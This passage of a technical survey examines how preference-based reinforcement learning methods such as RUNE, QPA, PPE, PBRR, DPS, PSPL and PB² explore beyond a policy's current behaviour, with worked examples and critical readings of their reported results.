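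The rule can help a lot when good behaviour is rare but present. If 1% of segments are trots, a pool of 500 has an over 99% chance of containing at least one. If the networks disagree about trots more than about anything else, the program will select one for a query, whereas 12 random queries would include one only 21% of the time.

But the networks may not disagree, because they are trained on the same answers. All three may mistake a trot for a kind of fall and confidently rate it low. They may also disagree most about things that don't matter, such as which of two strange falls is worse. In experiments, Lee and colleagues got higher returns on the four-legged robot by asking about uncertain pairs, but Hu and colleagues point out that in earlier studies elaborate selection rules often did little better than random choice.

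Selection matters most in offline PbRL, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute the poor use of queries in this setting to inefficient exploration and to policies that exploit errors in the learned reward. Their algorithm explores within the dataset, so it can show people a neglected behaviour only if the dataset contains a recording of it.

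### A bonus for uncertain rewards

An agent that can still act in its environment can use the same disagreement to decide where to go. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call their method RUNE. It trains the policy on

$$r_{\text{total}}(s,a) = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s,a) + b_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s,a), \qquad b_t = b_0(1-\rho)^t,$$

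where $\hat r_{\text{mean}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards that three networks predict for action $a$ in state $s$. The second term is an exploration bonus. Its weight $b_t$ shrinks at the rate ρ, so the agent explores early and later concentrates on the predicted reward.

Suppose the three networks all give shuffling a reward of 0.6 per step, while they give trotting 0.9, 0.3 and 0. The mean for trotting is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.37. With a weight of 1 on the standard deviation, trotting is worth 0.77, more than shuffling, so the agent tries it and produces clips of it for the teacher. With a weight of 0.5, trotting is worth only 0.59, so the agent keeps shuffling. If the weight decays below about 0.53 before anyone has compared the two gaits, the agent returns to shuffling anyway.

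Liang and colleagues added the bonus to PEBBLE and tested it on a simulated robot arm, with a simulated teacher that never made mistakes and five runs per setting. When the arm had to sweep an object into a hole, PEBBLE's average success rate after 10,000 answers was 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4. All five runs with RUNE succeeded every time. Four PEBBLE runs that always succeeded and one that always failed would give these figures, so the improvement appears to come from a single run. A remedy for premature convergence should prevent such failures, but one run is weak evidence that RUNE does.

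On another task, unlocking a door, RUNE averaged 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4 after both 2,500 and 5,000 answers, while PEBBLE averaged 0.64 and 0.66 respectively. The bonus seems to have made failure less common, but one run in five probably still failed completely.

Long tasks are harder because the agent has to get close to a promising behaviour before it can collect the bonus there. *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that nothing guarantees it will do so in a large environment with a long sequence of steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried RUNE's bonus in their four tasks, and it caught up with their own method only in the traffic task. They suggest that even the most uncertain treatments in the insulin task may be of little use for finding good ones.

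A more selective bonus takes account of what people have already liked. *SENIOR* pays the agent according to the ratio

$$g(p) = \frac{\hat f_P(p)}{\hat f_E(p)},$$

where $\hat f_P$ measures how densely the preference data cover a state $p$ and $\hat f_E$ how densely the agent's experience covers it. As *SENIOR* (2025) explains, the aim is to send the agent to states that people favour but that it seldom visits. A state with a density of 0.3 in the preference data and 0.1 in the agent's experience scores 3. A state that is absent from the preference data scores close to zero, however unfamiliar it is. The bonus can bring the agent back to a trot that someone liked in one early clip, but it offers no reason to look for a gait that nobody has seen.

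*UBP2* (2026) combines exploration driven by uncertainty with a learned model of the environment's dynamics. It learns the reward from scratch while the agent interacts with the environment, unlike earlier methods that relied on demonstrations, pre-trained reward models or recorded data.

### Questions about recent behaviour only

Hu and colleagues took the opposite view, arguing that many supposedly informative queries waste the teacher's time because they show behaviour the policy no longer produces. They call this query–policy misalignment. Their remedy, QPA, usually draws random pairs from the last ten trajectories. It uses a single reward model and does not measure disagreement.

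In one illustration of the problem, an agent has to cross a square from (1, 1) to a goal at (10, 10). It can move up to one unit along each axis per step, so the fastest route takes nine steps along the diagonal. The teacher answers eight queries in total, each time choosing between two five-step segments. The researchers ran PEBBLE with random selection, with disagreement sampling and with queries limited to recent behaviour. Random selection and disagreement sampling mostly picked segments from parts of the square that the current policy didn't visit. The agent learned much faster when the queries were limited to its recent behaviour.

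The researchers then used three tasks with simulated walking and running robots to calculate how likely the current policy was to produce the actions in the queried segments. The likelihood was low for PEBBLE's queries. Querying recent segments instead, with no other change, raised both the likelihood and the return.

The full method also beat PEBBLE in the main experiments. The table gives the average true return, or the success rate for the door task, with the standard deviation over five runs.

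| Task and number of queries | PEBBLE | QPA | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, 60 | 205 ± 103 | 672 ± 129 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking, 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking, 150 | 571 ± 168 | 862 ± 128 | 949 |
| Four-legged walking, 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing, 5,000 | 28 ± 44 | 79 ± 89 | 503 |
| Humanoid standing, 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
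| Opening a door, 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 84% ± 15 | 100% |

These margins overstate the effect of the query rule because QPA makes two other changes. It takes half of the policy's training experience from recent trajectories, and it cuts each answered pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips to give the reward model more training data. When the researchers added the changes one at a time, recent queries helped on their own, but the full benefit also required the change to the policy's experience.

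On the door task, PEBBLE's mean of 80% and standard deviation of 40 again fit four successful runs and one that never opened the door. None of QPA's five runs can have failed completely, because its mean was 84% and a single complete failure would have limited it to 80%. So, at least on this task, restricting the queries did not make runs more likely to get stuck.

The researchers also tested whether a wider choice of queries would improve QPA. They drew 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent trajectories. Performance fell on the walking and running tasks. They take this as evidence that exploring through queries wastes feedback, and argue that a random draw from the buffer finds high-reward behaviour only by chance.

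That chance can be very small, as the earlier example of the four-legged robot shows. Suppose half of the buffer dates from when the robot trotted in 1% of segments and half from when it trotted in 0.1%. If six of the 12 queries come from the whole buffer, the probability that at least one query includes a trot rises from 2.4% to 7.5%. But those six queries mostly show old shuffles and falls, and the teacher's answers about them do little to improve the current policy.

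The test therefore shows that old behaviour makes poor queries, but not whether new behaviour would too, because the buffer contains only what the agent has already done. The agent still explored through its own actions, since QPA, like PEBBLE, uses soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. When Hu and colleagues removed that reward, QPA's results got worse. They conclude that exploring with the policy helps, while exploring with the queries can waste the teacher's answers.

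Their theoretical argument has a similar limit. Let δ be the reward model's average error over what the current policy does, and let α be the additional error in estimating long-term value. If a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, the average error in the policy's estimated value is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

With γ at 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to an error of 1 in the estimate of the current policy's value. More accurate rewards for recent behaviour therefore improve that estimate. But the average covers only the states and actions that this policy produces, so the bound would hold equally well for a robot that shuffles perfectly and never trots.

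QPA therefore suits tasks in which small changes to the current behaviour keep improving it. Walking is often like this, since a slightly faster or steadier step earns a slightly higher reward. But when a policy is stuck in a local optimum, people who compare only its recent behaviour can't see that better behaviour exists elsewhere. Driss and colleagues therefore draw their queries from the recent behaviour of several different policies.

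Even QPA can make the pool too narrow. Hu and colleagues compared pools of the last 5, 10 and 50 trajectories. The pool of 50 did not help on the four-legged running task, which they attribute to outdated behaviour. But the pool of 5 was not always better than the pool of 10. They suggest that segments from such a small pool are often too similar for the comparison to be informative, as in the example of the two shuffles.

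### New behaviour close to the current policy

Proximal policy exploration (PPE) tries to supply queries that are new to the reward model but still relevant to the policy. In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the narrow range of behaviour in the preference buffer, the collection of comparisons that people have answered. They argue that errors just beyond the current policy's range do the most damage, because the policy's next steps depend on them.

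PPE has two parts. The first sends the agent into regions near its current behaviour that earlier sampling neglected. The second draws queries from a mix of behaviour the buffer already covers and behaviour it does not. In the paper's continuous control experiments, PPE used both human feedback and the agent's own experience more efficiently than the comparison methods. *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, put more weight on accuracy near the policy, but also reported that more diverse feedback made the method substantially more efficient.

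In the four-legged example, suppose the robot's nearby variations include a springier step that turns into a trot 5% of the time. If half of the 24 segments come from these variations and half from ordinary behaviour with 1% trots, the chance that at least one segment shows a trot is 52%, compared with 21% if all 24 come from ordinary behaviour. The ordinary segments still let the teacher correct errors about what the robot already does.

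PPE's result is compatible with QPA's test, in which mixing in wider behaviour lowered performance, if what matters is how likely the policy is to adopt a behaviour once someone prefers it. QPA's test added behaviour the policy no longer produced, and an answer about an abandoned gait rarely changes what the policy does. PPE adds slight variations that the policy could adopt next, so an answer about one of them can determine the direction of the next update.

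PPE makes training less likely to overlook a better behaviour close to the current one, but finding one far away takes a different kind of search. If the robot had to pass through several clumsy gaits before it could trot, variations close to the shuffle would all look worse than the shuffle. The teacher would correctly reject them, and the search would stay near the shuffle.

### When fitting the reward closes off options

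A well-chosen query can still lead to a narrow policy if the reward model learns the wrong thing from the answer. The standard loss depends only on the difference between the two behaviours' rewards, so the model can fit the answer by raising the reward of the preferred behaviour or by lowering the reward of the other. These changes have different effects on what the agent tries next.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied this choice in preference-based reward repair (PBRR), their method for learning a correction to a flawed hand-written reward. In each round, the teacher compares runs of the current policy with runs of a reference policy, a fixed policy that someone supplies, such as one that imitates past lockdown decisions.

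A simplified version of an example from their paper has four options. The current policy picks option 1 because that option has the highest hand-written reward. The reference policy always picks option 2, which the teacher prefers. Suppose training continues until option 2's reward is 3 higher than option 1's, which corresponds to a 95% preference under the Bradley–Terry model.

| Option | True reward | Hand-written reward | After the standard loss | After lowering only the loser |
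|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (current policy) | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 2 (reference policy) | 6 | 4 | 8.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The standard loss raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's by the same amount. Option 2 rises to 8.5 and overtakes option 3, so the policy starts to copy the reference policy. Later queries compare option 2 with itself, and nobody learns that option 3 is better. If the loss instead lowers only the loser's reward, option 3 is left with the highest reward, so the policy tries it next and reaches the best option after one answer.

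The same thing happened in the tomato grid. The reference policy visited only three tomatoes, but its runs usually beat those of the policy that headed for the sprinkler. With the standard loss, the learned reward overvalued the steps that the reference policy took. The new policy took those steps too and ignored the tomatoes on the right.

PBRR avoids this by adding two penalties to the standard loss:

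$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{D^+}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{D^-}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big].$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction to the reward of run $\tau$. $D^+$ contains the pairs that the hand-written reward ranked correctly, and the first penalty discourages any correction to their rewards. $D^-$ contains the pairs that it ranked wrongly, and the second penalty discourages changes to the preferred run's reward, so most of the correction lowers the other run's reward. Behaviour that nobody has compared tends to keep its original reward, and if that reward is high, the agent will eventually try it. Researchers use the term optimism for keeping an untested option's value high until there is evidence against it.

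The penalties weaken during training so that the model can still learn the true reward. The researchers set both weights to 10 divided by the number of pairs that the hand-written reward had ranked correctly. With 100 such pairs, each weight is 0.1.

Replacing this loss with the standard one lowered the true return and made results less stable in all four tasks. The choice of queries also mattered, since two competing methods of reward repair matched PBRR only in the traffic task when they used the new loss. The results come from three runs per setting, with a simulated teacher that followed the Bradley–Terry model.

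Optimism can make PBRR miss an option whose hand-written reward is too low, as the paper shows with a second small example. If the true reward of option 4 were 12 instead of 2, PBRR would still move to option 3 after the first answer. The next query would compare option 3 with option 2, and the teacher would prefer option 3. The hand-written reward already ranks them that way, so nothing changes, and the agent never tries option 4. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing it is at least as good as the reference policy, under assumptions that include noise-free answers, but this does not rule out premature convergence.

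They also describe a version that searches more widely. It keeps track of every policy that could still be the best and, when necessary, selects for comparison the two that differ most in ways the answers have not yet settled. They bound the total reward lost during learning with this version, but only for returns that are linear functions of known features. The calculation is intractable for complex learned rewards, so they left this version out of their experiments.

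PBRR also needs many answers. Each round uses 361 comparisons between complete runs in the tomato grid and 6,241 in the pandemic task. The 361 comparisons pair each of 19 runs of the current policy with each of 19 runs of the reference policy, so the teacher sees only 38 runs. A teacher can therefore give many answers while seeing a narrow range of behaviour. The researchers simulated the answers because collecting so many from human experts would have cost too much.

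### Queries that people can answer

A query can be informative in theory but too hard for a person to answer. Mu, Hu and colleagues write in *CLARIFY* that people often struggle to state a clear preference between similar segments. Their method learns a numerical representation of trajectories from the preferences, so it can choose pairs that are easier to tell apart. In the robot example, this would help avoid queries that compare two shuffles, but it could only show a trot instead if the recordings contained one.

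People can also overlook aspects of a task when they teach a robot. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the teaching data to identify features the person conveyed poorly, then directs preference queries at those features and explains to the person what to look for. Earlier methods asked the person to teach those features again. In simulation, with few queries, the targeting did up to 30.8% better than standard active preference learning. This figure measures only the choice of queries, and tests with people are needed to measure how much the explanations help. Such targeting could also prevent some premature convergence, because a reward model that has learned nothing about a feature cannot recognise a behaviour that is better in that respect.

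Hu and colleagues also tested QPA with human answers. Two of the researchers gave 100 answers about a simulated cheetah that was learning to run, and they could skip pairs that were too hard to judge. QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. This suggests that its advantage does not depend entirely on a simulated teacher, but the test covered only one task, and both raters knew the research.

The test also showed how a hidden reward can misrepresent what people want. The simulated teacher judged only forward speed, so it ranked a cheetah that slid forward while lying down above one that stood still. Agents trained on its answers moved aggressively and sometimes rolled over, but the hidden reward alone could still have scored them above the agents trained on human answers, which ran more naturally.

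## Training several policies that must behave differently

Once a policy has settled on shuffling, nearly all the new behaviour it adds to the recordings is shuffling, no matter which rule selects the queries. A second policy that behaves differently could add the behaviour that is missing. Researchers have therefore trained several policies at once and compared their behaviour. In some methods, each policy is trained on a different estimate of what people want. In others, all the policies share one learned reward and receive a bonus for behaving in distinguishable ways.

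### Dueling posterior sampling

Many reward functions fit the preferences collected so far. A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over them, called the posterior, and updates it after each new preference. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) introduces DPS, an algorithm that starts each round by drawing two reward functions at random from the posterior. It also draws two models of the environment's dynamics, which predict the next state after each action. DPS pairs each reward function with a dynamics model, computes the best policy for each pair, runs both policies once and collects a preference between the two runs. It then updates the posterior with this preference before the next round.

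Acting on a random draw from the posterior is called Thompson sampling. It chooses each policy with a probability equal to the chance that the policy is the best one, given the answers so far. While the posterior is wide, the two draws tend to differ, so the person sees different behaviour. As answers accumulate, the draws become more alike, and exploration fades without a set schedule.

In the version that Novoseller and colleagues analyse, a vector counts how often a run took each action in each state. Let $x_i$ be the difference between the two runs' vectors in round $i$, and let $y_i$ be ½ or −½ depending on which run won. The estimated rewards and the draws are then

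$$\hat r = M^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad M = I + \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}, \qquad \tilde r \sim \mathcal N\big(\hat r,\; c^2 M^{-1}\big),$$

where $c$ is a scale factor that grows slowly with the number of rounds.

Suppose a robot can take route A, B or C, each of which counts as one action, and a person has preferred A to B ten times. With $c$ at 1, the estimated rewards are 0.24 for A, −0.24 for B and 0 for C. The standard deviation is 0.72 for A and B but still 1 for C, which nobody has compared with anything. C ranks first in about 42% of draws, so at least one of the two policies takes C in roughly two rounds out of three. The 42% would be the same if the person had preferred A to B a hundred times, and only a comparison that involves C can change it much.

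The proof that DPS finds the best policy uses the same fact. If the agent stopped visiting some state, the uncertainty about its reward would remain, and sooner or later the reward drawn for it would be high enough to send a policy there. Novoseller and colleagues show that, with high probability, the sampled policies converge to the best one. The total reward lost over $T$ steps eventually grows no faster than $S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. Because this bound grows with the square root of $T$, the average loss per step shrinks to zero. The result requires finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that the chance of preferring a run rises linearly with the difference in reward, unlike in the Bradley–Terry model.

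RiverSwim, one of the three simulated tasks used to test DPS, is designed to make it easy to get stuck on a small reward. It has six states and two actions. Always choosing one action quickly earns the small reward, while always choosing the other gives the best chance of reaching a much larger one. Across 100 runs per setting, with simulated preferences, DPS did much better than an earlier method that explores by taking random actions. It was also competitive with an algorithm that received the numerical rewards.

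On RiverSwim, most versions of DPS did best when the teacher made some mistakes. Novoseller and colleagues write that the local optimum was harder to escape when the teacher's answers were least noisy. This is likely because an accurate teacher reliably prefers a run that collects the small reward to one that heads toward the goal but doesn't reach it.

### Neural ensembles as a substitute for the posterior

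Route C stays uncertain in the example because it has its own parameter, which answers about A and B don't change. A robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings never visits the same state twice, so its reward model has to generalise from the states people have judged to those they have not. A neural network does this, but it gives a single estimate and no posterior.

Thompson sampling usually draws its reward function from an ensemble of networks as a substitute for the exact posterior. But the networks all learn from the same preference answers, so they may all give a trot the low reward they give a fall. Every draw then yields effectively the same reward function, and Thompson sampling no longer encourages a policy to try a trot.

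Driss and colleagues tested this substitution. Their baseline, TS, trains three agents, each on a different reward network from a standard ensemble. In a plot from the plane-navigation task, the three reward functions look nearly alike and the agents' paths overlap heavily. On the walking tasks, TS earned returns very similar to those of QPA, which uses one reward model and one agent. They conclude that a standard ensemble represents people's possible preferences no better than a single network does.

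There are better ways to approximate a posterior, so this does not count against posterior sampling itself. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025; AISTATS 2026) presents one in an algorithm called posterior sampling for preference learning (PSPL). Like DPS, PSPL draws two reward functions and two models of the dynamics in each round and compares the resulting policies. Unlike DPS, it starts from a stock of recorded comparisons, which may come from an unreliable rater. It is also designed only to produce a good final policy, whereas DPS is designed to lose little reward while it learns, so PSPL can use every new query for exploration.

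To obtain a draw, PSPL fits the reward to randomly altered data. Leaving out the terms for the rater's competence and for the dynamics, and taking a standard normal prior, it minimises

$$\sum_{\text{new answers}} \zeta_t\,\ell_t(\theta) \;+\; \sum_{\text{recorded answers}} \omega_n\,\ell_n(\theta) \;+\; \tfrac12\,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of reward parameters and $\ell$ is the loss on one answer. The weight $\zeta_t$ is 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0, and $\omega_n$ is 1 with probability 0.6. The vector $\theta'$ is drawn at random from the prior. Solving the problem twice, with new random draws each time, gives the two reward functions.

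Each random element adds disagreement that a plain ensemble lacks. Dropping answers makes the draws disagree where there is little evidence. If only one new answer involves a trot, a quarter of the draws leave it out. The random $\theta'$ makes the draws disagree where there is no evidence. In the example of the three routes, no answer involves C, so its fitted reward comes entirely from $\theta'$, and C remains a candidate. This works cleanly because the reward is linear in features that the algorithm knows in advance, an assumption PSPL shares with DPS.

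For $K$ new comparisons of runs that last $H$ steps, the shortfall of PSPL's final policy is at most of order $\sqrt{S^2AH^3/K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The bound also shrinks exponentially as the number of recorded answers grows and the rater becomes more expert. It has no separate term for the variety of recorded behaviour, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that poor coverage should make the bound worse. Even a thousand recorded comparisons would give little reason to trust the result if they all showed near-identical shuffles.

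On RiverSwim and a car-on-a-hill task, PSPL had lower regret than DPS and LPbRL, an earlier method that explores through optimism instead of posterior sampling. Unlike PSPL and DPS, LPbRL started without the recorded comparisons. In an image-generation test built on a public collection of over 500,000 human comparisons, PSPL's images for sample prompts earned higher rewards than those of DPS. These results concern the quality of the final policy. They include no comparison with an ordinary neural ensemble, so they do not show how much the random weights and prior draws contribute.

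### How PB² works

PB², which Driss and colleagues published at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference, makes the policies differ directly instead of sampling reward functions. Its bonus comes from DIAYN, the method in *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), which learns a set of skills without any task reward. In DIAYN, a network called the discriminator predicts which skill led to a given state. A skill gets more reward when the prediction is correct, so, as *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) explains, it benefits from visiting states that distinguish it from the other skills.

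SMERL, the method in *One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020), added a task. It looks for several different solutions to the same problem, so that if conditions change and one fails, another may still work. It gives the bonus only to policies that are close to optimal, which requires knowing the best achievable return. In PbRL that return is unknown, because the reward changes with every batch of answers. PB² uses the return of one of its agents instead.

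That agent is the anchor. The standard setup has two further agents, the explorers. All three have their own policy networks and replay buffers but share one reward model. Training goes as follows:

1. Before the first query, all the agents explore for novelty alone, as in PEBBLE.
2. The agents act in the environment. At each feedback session, the program takes recent trajectories from all three, pairs random segments and puts the pairs to the teacher. The walking tasks use ten queries per session.
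3. The program refits the reward model and recalculates the rewards stored in the replay buffers.
4. It copies the anchor's policy and value networks into both explorers.
5. For a while, typically 5,000 steps, every agent trains on the learned reward alone.
6. After this pause, the anchor carries on as before. An explorer also receives the discriminator bonus, provided that its average learned return is at least 90% of the anchor's.
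7. The discriminator keeps training on states from all three agents, and the cycle repeats until the query budget runs out.

At each step, explorer $i$ therefore tries to maximise

$$r(s,a) + \lambda\, g_i \log\frac{q(i \mid s)}{1/3}, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R_i \ge 0.9\,R_{\text{anchor}},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the learned reward, $R$ an agent's average learned return, and $q(i \mid s)$ the discriminator's probability that state $s$ came from explorer $i$. The factor $g_i$ acts as a gate. If the discriminator cannot tell the agents apart, it gives each a probability of 1/3 and the bonus is zero. A state it attributes to the explorer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a state it attributes to the explorer with only 5% confidence costs 1.90. The program then normalises these values and limits them to between −2 and 2. The weight λ is 0.25 for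 walking and 0.5 for navigation.

The pause gives the agents time to adapt to the new reward before they spread out again. Without it, the bonus might keep an explorer in a behaviour that earns less reward after the latest answers. Copying the anchor lets the explorers benefit from those answers at once and keeps them from drifting into behaviour that is new but useless. They also start each cycle with the anchor's return, which helps them qualify for the bonus.

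The drawback is that the explorers have to become different from the anchor again after every session. In the walking tasks, sessions are 20,000 steps apart, so an explorer has about 15,000 steps, or 15 episodes, to move away from the anchor before the next copy. In the navigation tasks, sessions are between 2,000 and 10,000 steps apart, so a full 5,000-step pause could outlast the shorter intervals, in which case the bonus would never apply.

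The bonus also rewards explorers for being distinguishable, not for discovering new behaviour. Once the discriminator identifies an explorer with certainty, the term before normalisation reaches log 3, or 1.10, and becoming more different adds nothing. Two explorers could settle into slightly different postures that the discriminator tells apart perfectly and still show the teacher the same shuffling gait. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* notes that DIAYN's training maximises a convex function of the states that a skill visits, so it can end in a local optimum. The agents' final behaviour may therefore depend on where they first happened to separate.

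### Results on walking and navigation

On the two-legged walker, PB² achieved an average return of about 750 over ten runs, compared with about 400 for QPA. The teacher in these tests guessed when segments were similar (ε = 0.1). With the same teacher and number of runs, Driss and colleagues report an average return of about 350 for PEBBLE.

The navigation tasks test the search more directly, because the agent gets only 4 to 20 queries. The table gives the average true return and standard deviation over five runs. Higher returns are better (−100 is better than −200).

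| Task and number of queries | PB² | TS | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane, 4 | −211 ± 59 | −321 ± 95 | −406 ± 165 | −324 ± 66 | −360 ± 79 |
| Plane, 6 | −141 ± 49 | −168 ± 46 | −285 ± 160 | −156 ± 41 | −205 ± 110 |
| Plane, 8 | −179 ± 71 | −214 ± 79 | −235 ± 155 | −196 ± 96 | −251 ± 82 |
| Plane, 10 | −127 ± 19 | −116 ± 14 | −112 ± 24 | −165 ± 71 | −147 ± 63 |
| Maze, 8 | 19 ± 4 | 30 ± 57 | 31 ± 37 | 33 ± 31 | 36 ± 36 |
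| Maze, 12 | 85 ± 45 | 73 ± 26 | 64 ± 55 | 81 ± 63 | 58 ± 38 |
| Maze, 16 | 132 ± 29 | 118 ± 71 | 116 ± 19 | 91 ± 60 | 66 ± 39 |
| Maze, 20 | 146 ± 29 | 107 ± 75 | 111 ± 14 | 98 ± 53 | 90 ± 50 |

PB² has the best average in six of the eight rows. Its clearest lead is on the plane after four queries, where it beats QPA by 194, about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference. After ten queries, QPA is slightly ahead. In the maze, PB² is last after eight queries and first from twelve on. Driss and colleagues report that it beats QPA there by 20–30% for most budgets from 12 to 20 queries, but their averages give 34%, 14% and 32%.

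Many of the other gaps are small compared with the spread. PEBBLE, which has a single agent, is within 20 points of PB² on the plane after six and eight queries. PB²'s average worsened from −141 at six queries to −179 at eight, so gaps of 20 points may be chance.

The table also only partly supports the claim that TS behaves like QPA. On the plane after six queries, TS averaged −168 and QPA −285, so TS was much closer to PB². After four queries, TS was ahead of QPA by 85. In the maze, their averages are nearly the same at every budget except 12, but the spreads differ. After 20 queries, the standard deviation is 75 for TS and 14 for QPA, so some TS runs must have done far better or worse than a typical QPA run. With five runs, these results don't prove that the ensemble helped, but they do mean that the claim depends mainly on the walking tasks, and that a similar average return is poor evidence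 of similar behaviour.

Experiments that vary one part of PB² at a time give better evidence for the bonus. On the two-legged walker with 100 queries, three agents without the bonus did worse than three agents with λ at 0.1 or 0.25. Three agents with λ at 1 also did worse than those, presumably because the bonus for being different was too large relative to the reward for walking. Removing the copying step lowered returns in the three walking tasks where the researchers tested it. They did not report this test for the maze, where preserving the agents' separate discoveries might matter more.

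Driss and colleagues argue that people would find PB²'s pairs easier to judge because the agents behave more distinctly, but their experiments used only a simulated teacher. The discriminator receives the robot's full state, including joint speeds, so it can detect differences that nobody would notice in a video.

### When the gate works against the search

The 90% rule fails when learned returns are negative, which can happen because the reward model's output lies between −1 and 1. If the anchor's return is −100, the threshold is −90. An explorer just copied from the anchor also has a return of about −100, so it gets no bonus until its return is 10 higher than the anchor's. The population therefore stops exploring when its best policy has a poor learned return.

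The rule is also unreliable when returns are positive. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences in reward, so the zero point of the learned return is arbitrary, but the rule's result depends on it because the rule multiplies the return. For example, an explorer with a return of 85 misses the threshold of 90 set by an anchor with a return of 100. Adding 100 to every return leaves all predicted preferences unchanged, but the explorer now has 185 against a threshold of 180 and receives the bonus. A tolerance that doesn't depend on the zero point, such as a fixed share of the gap in return between good and bad recorded runs, would avoid this.

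A worse problem arises when the way to a better behaviour looks bad under the current reward. The four-legged robot that shuffles in nearly all its segments and almost never trots shows how. With a single policy that trots in 0.1% of segments, the next 12 queries had a 2.4% chance of including a trot. Now let three agents supply 8 of the 24 segments each, and let one explorer trot in 20% of its segments. The chance that the teacher sees at least one trot becomes

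$$1 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.83.$$

A trot has a return of 8 and a shuffle has a return of 5, so the teacher will compare them correctly. Random pairing matches about 70% of the explorer's segments with a segment from another agent.

How often an explorer can trot depends on how the reward model already scores trotting. Suppose it gives shuffling 0.5 per step and trotting 0.3. An explorer that trots a fifth of the time averages 0.46, which is 92% of the anchor's return, so it keeps its bonus. The bonus can also be worth more than the 0.2 it loses on each trotting step. If the model instead scores trotting as a kind of fall, at −0.5, the same explorer averages 0.3 and loses the bonus. To stay above 90%, it could trot at most 5% of the time, which would reduce the chance of showing a trot to 34%. Even 5% is optimistic, because each trotting step would lose 1 in learned reward and the weighted bonus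 can add at most 0.5.

PB² therefore helps most when the reward model's estimate for a better behaviour is uncertain or slightly too low, and does little when the estimate is confidently wrong. The same limit weakens the paper's claim that the gate guarantees at least single-agent performance, because the gate compares learned returns. On true return, PB² fell behind QPA in two rows of the table.

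Copying can also undo a success. Suppose the teacher prefers the trot and the reward model learns to score trotting higher, but the program overwrites the explorer that can trot with an anchor that cannot. The explorer has to relearn the gait from the recordings in its replay buffer, and the anchor has to find it by following the improved reward. This worked in at least one maze run, shown by Driss and colleagues, in which the third agent found a better path after 12 queries. The reward model learned from comparisons between that path and the other agents' routes, and by 16 queries all three agents were heading for the better region.

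This is also why PB²'s wider queries can help when those in the QPA experiments did not. Hu and colleagues widened the QPA queries with behaviour from the whole replay buffer, most of which the policy had abandoned. PB² takes its segments from current policies, and rewards them for differing only while they do nearly as well as the anchor under the learned reward. The answers are therefore about behaviour an agent can already produce. However, recency may matter less than this suggests. When Driss and colleagues dropped the restriction to recent behaviour but kept the copying, PB² remained competitive in some of the walking tasks.

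### Asking people what counts as different

A discriminator rewards any difference it can detect. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses human feedback to learn which differences matter. Its method, QDHF, builds on quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions of different kinds rather than a single best one.

The underlying algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive of solutions in a grid. For a robot arm, each cell might stand for a position of the hand. The algorithm makes random changes to copies of stored solutions and tests the results. A new solution enters its cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the one already there. A poor solution can therefore survive because it is the best found so far for its cell, and later changes can turn it into a good one. Under PB²'s gate, such a solution would get no bonus.

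Normally someone has to decide by hand what the axes of the grid measure. QDHF shows a person a reference solution and two others and asks which of the two is more similar to it. A network places every solution at a point $z$ in two dimensions, and training minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1,z_2) - D(z_1,z_3)\big),$$

where $z_1$ is the reference, $z_2$ the solution that the person found more similar, $D$ the distance and $m$ a margin. The loss is zero once the dissimilar solution lies further away than the similar one by at least $m$. The two dimensions then serve as the axes of the grid.

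QDHF collects its judgements in four equal batches, at the start of the search and after 10%, 25% and 50% of it. This timing made a large difference in a test on a simulated arm with 1,000 judgements, scored by adding up the quality of the best solution in each cell and scaling the total to 100. QDHF averaged 72.5 over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.9. A version that used all its judgements on random solutions at the start averaged 54.5, and a search that used the true measure of difference reached 74.8. QDHF still beat the early-judgement version when Ding and colleagues reversed a fifth of QDHF's judgements.

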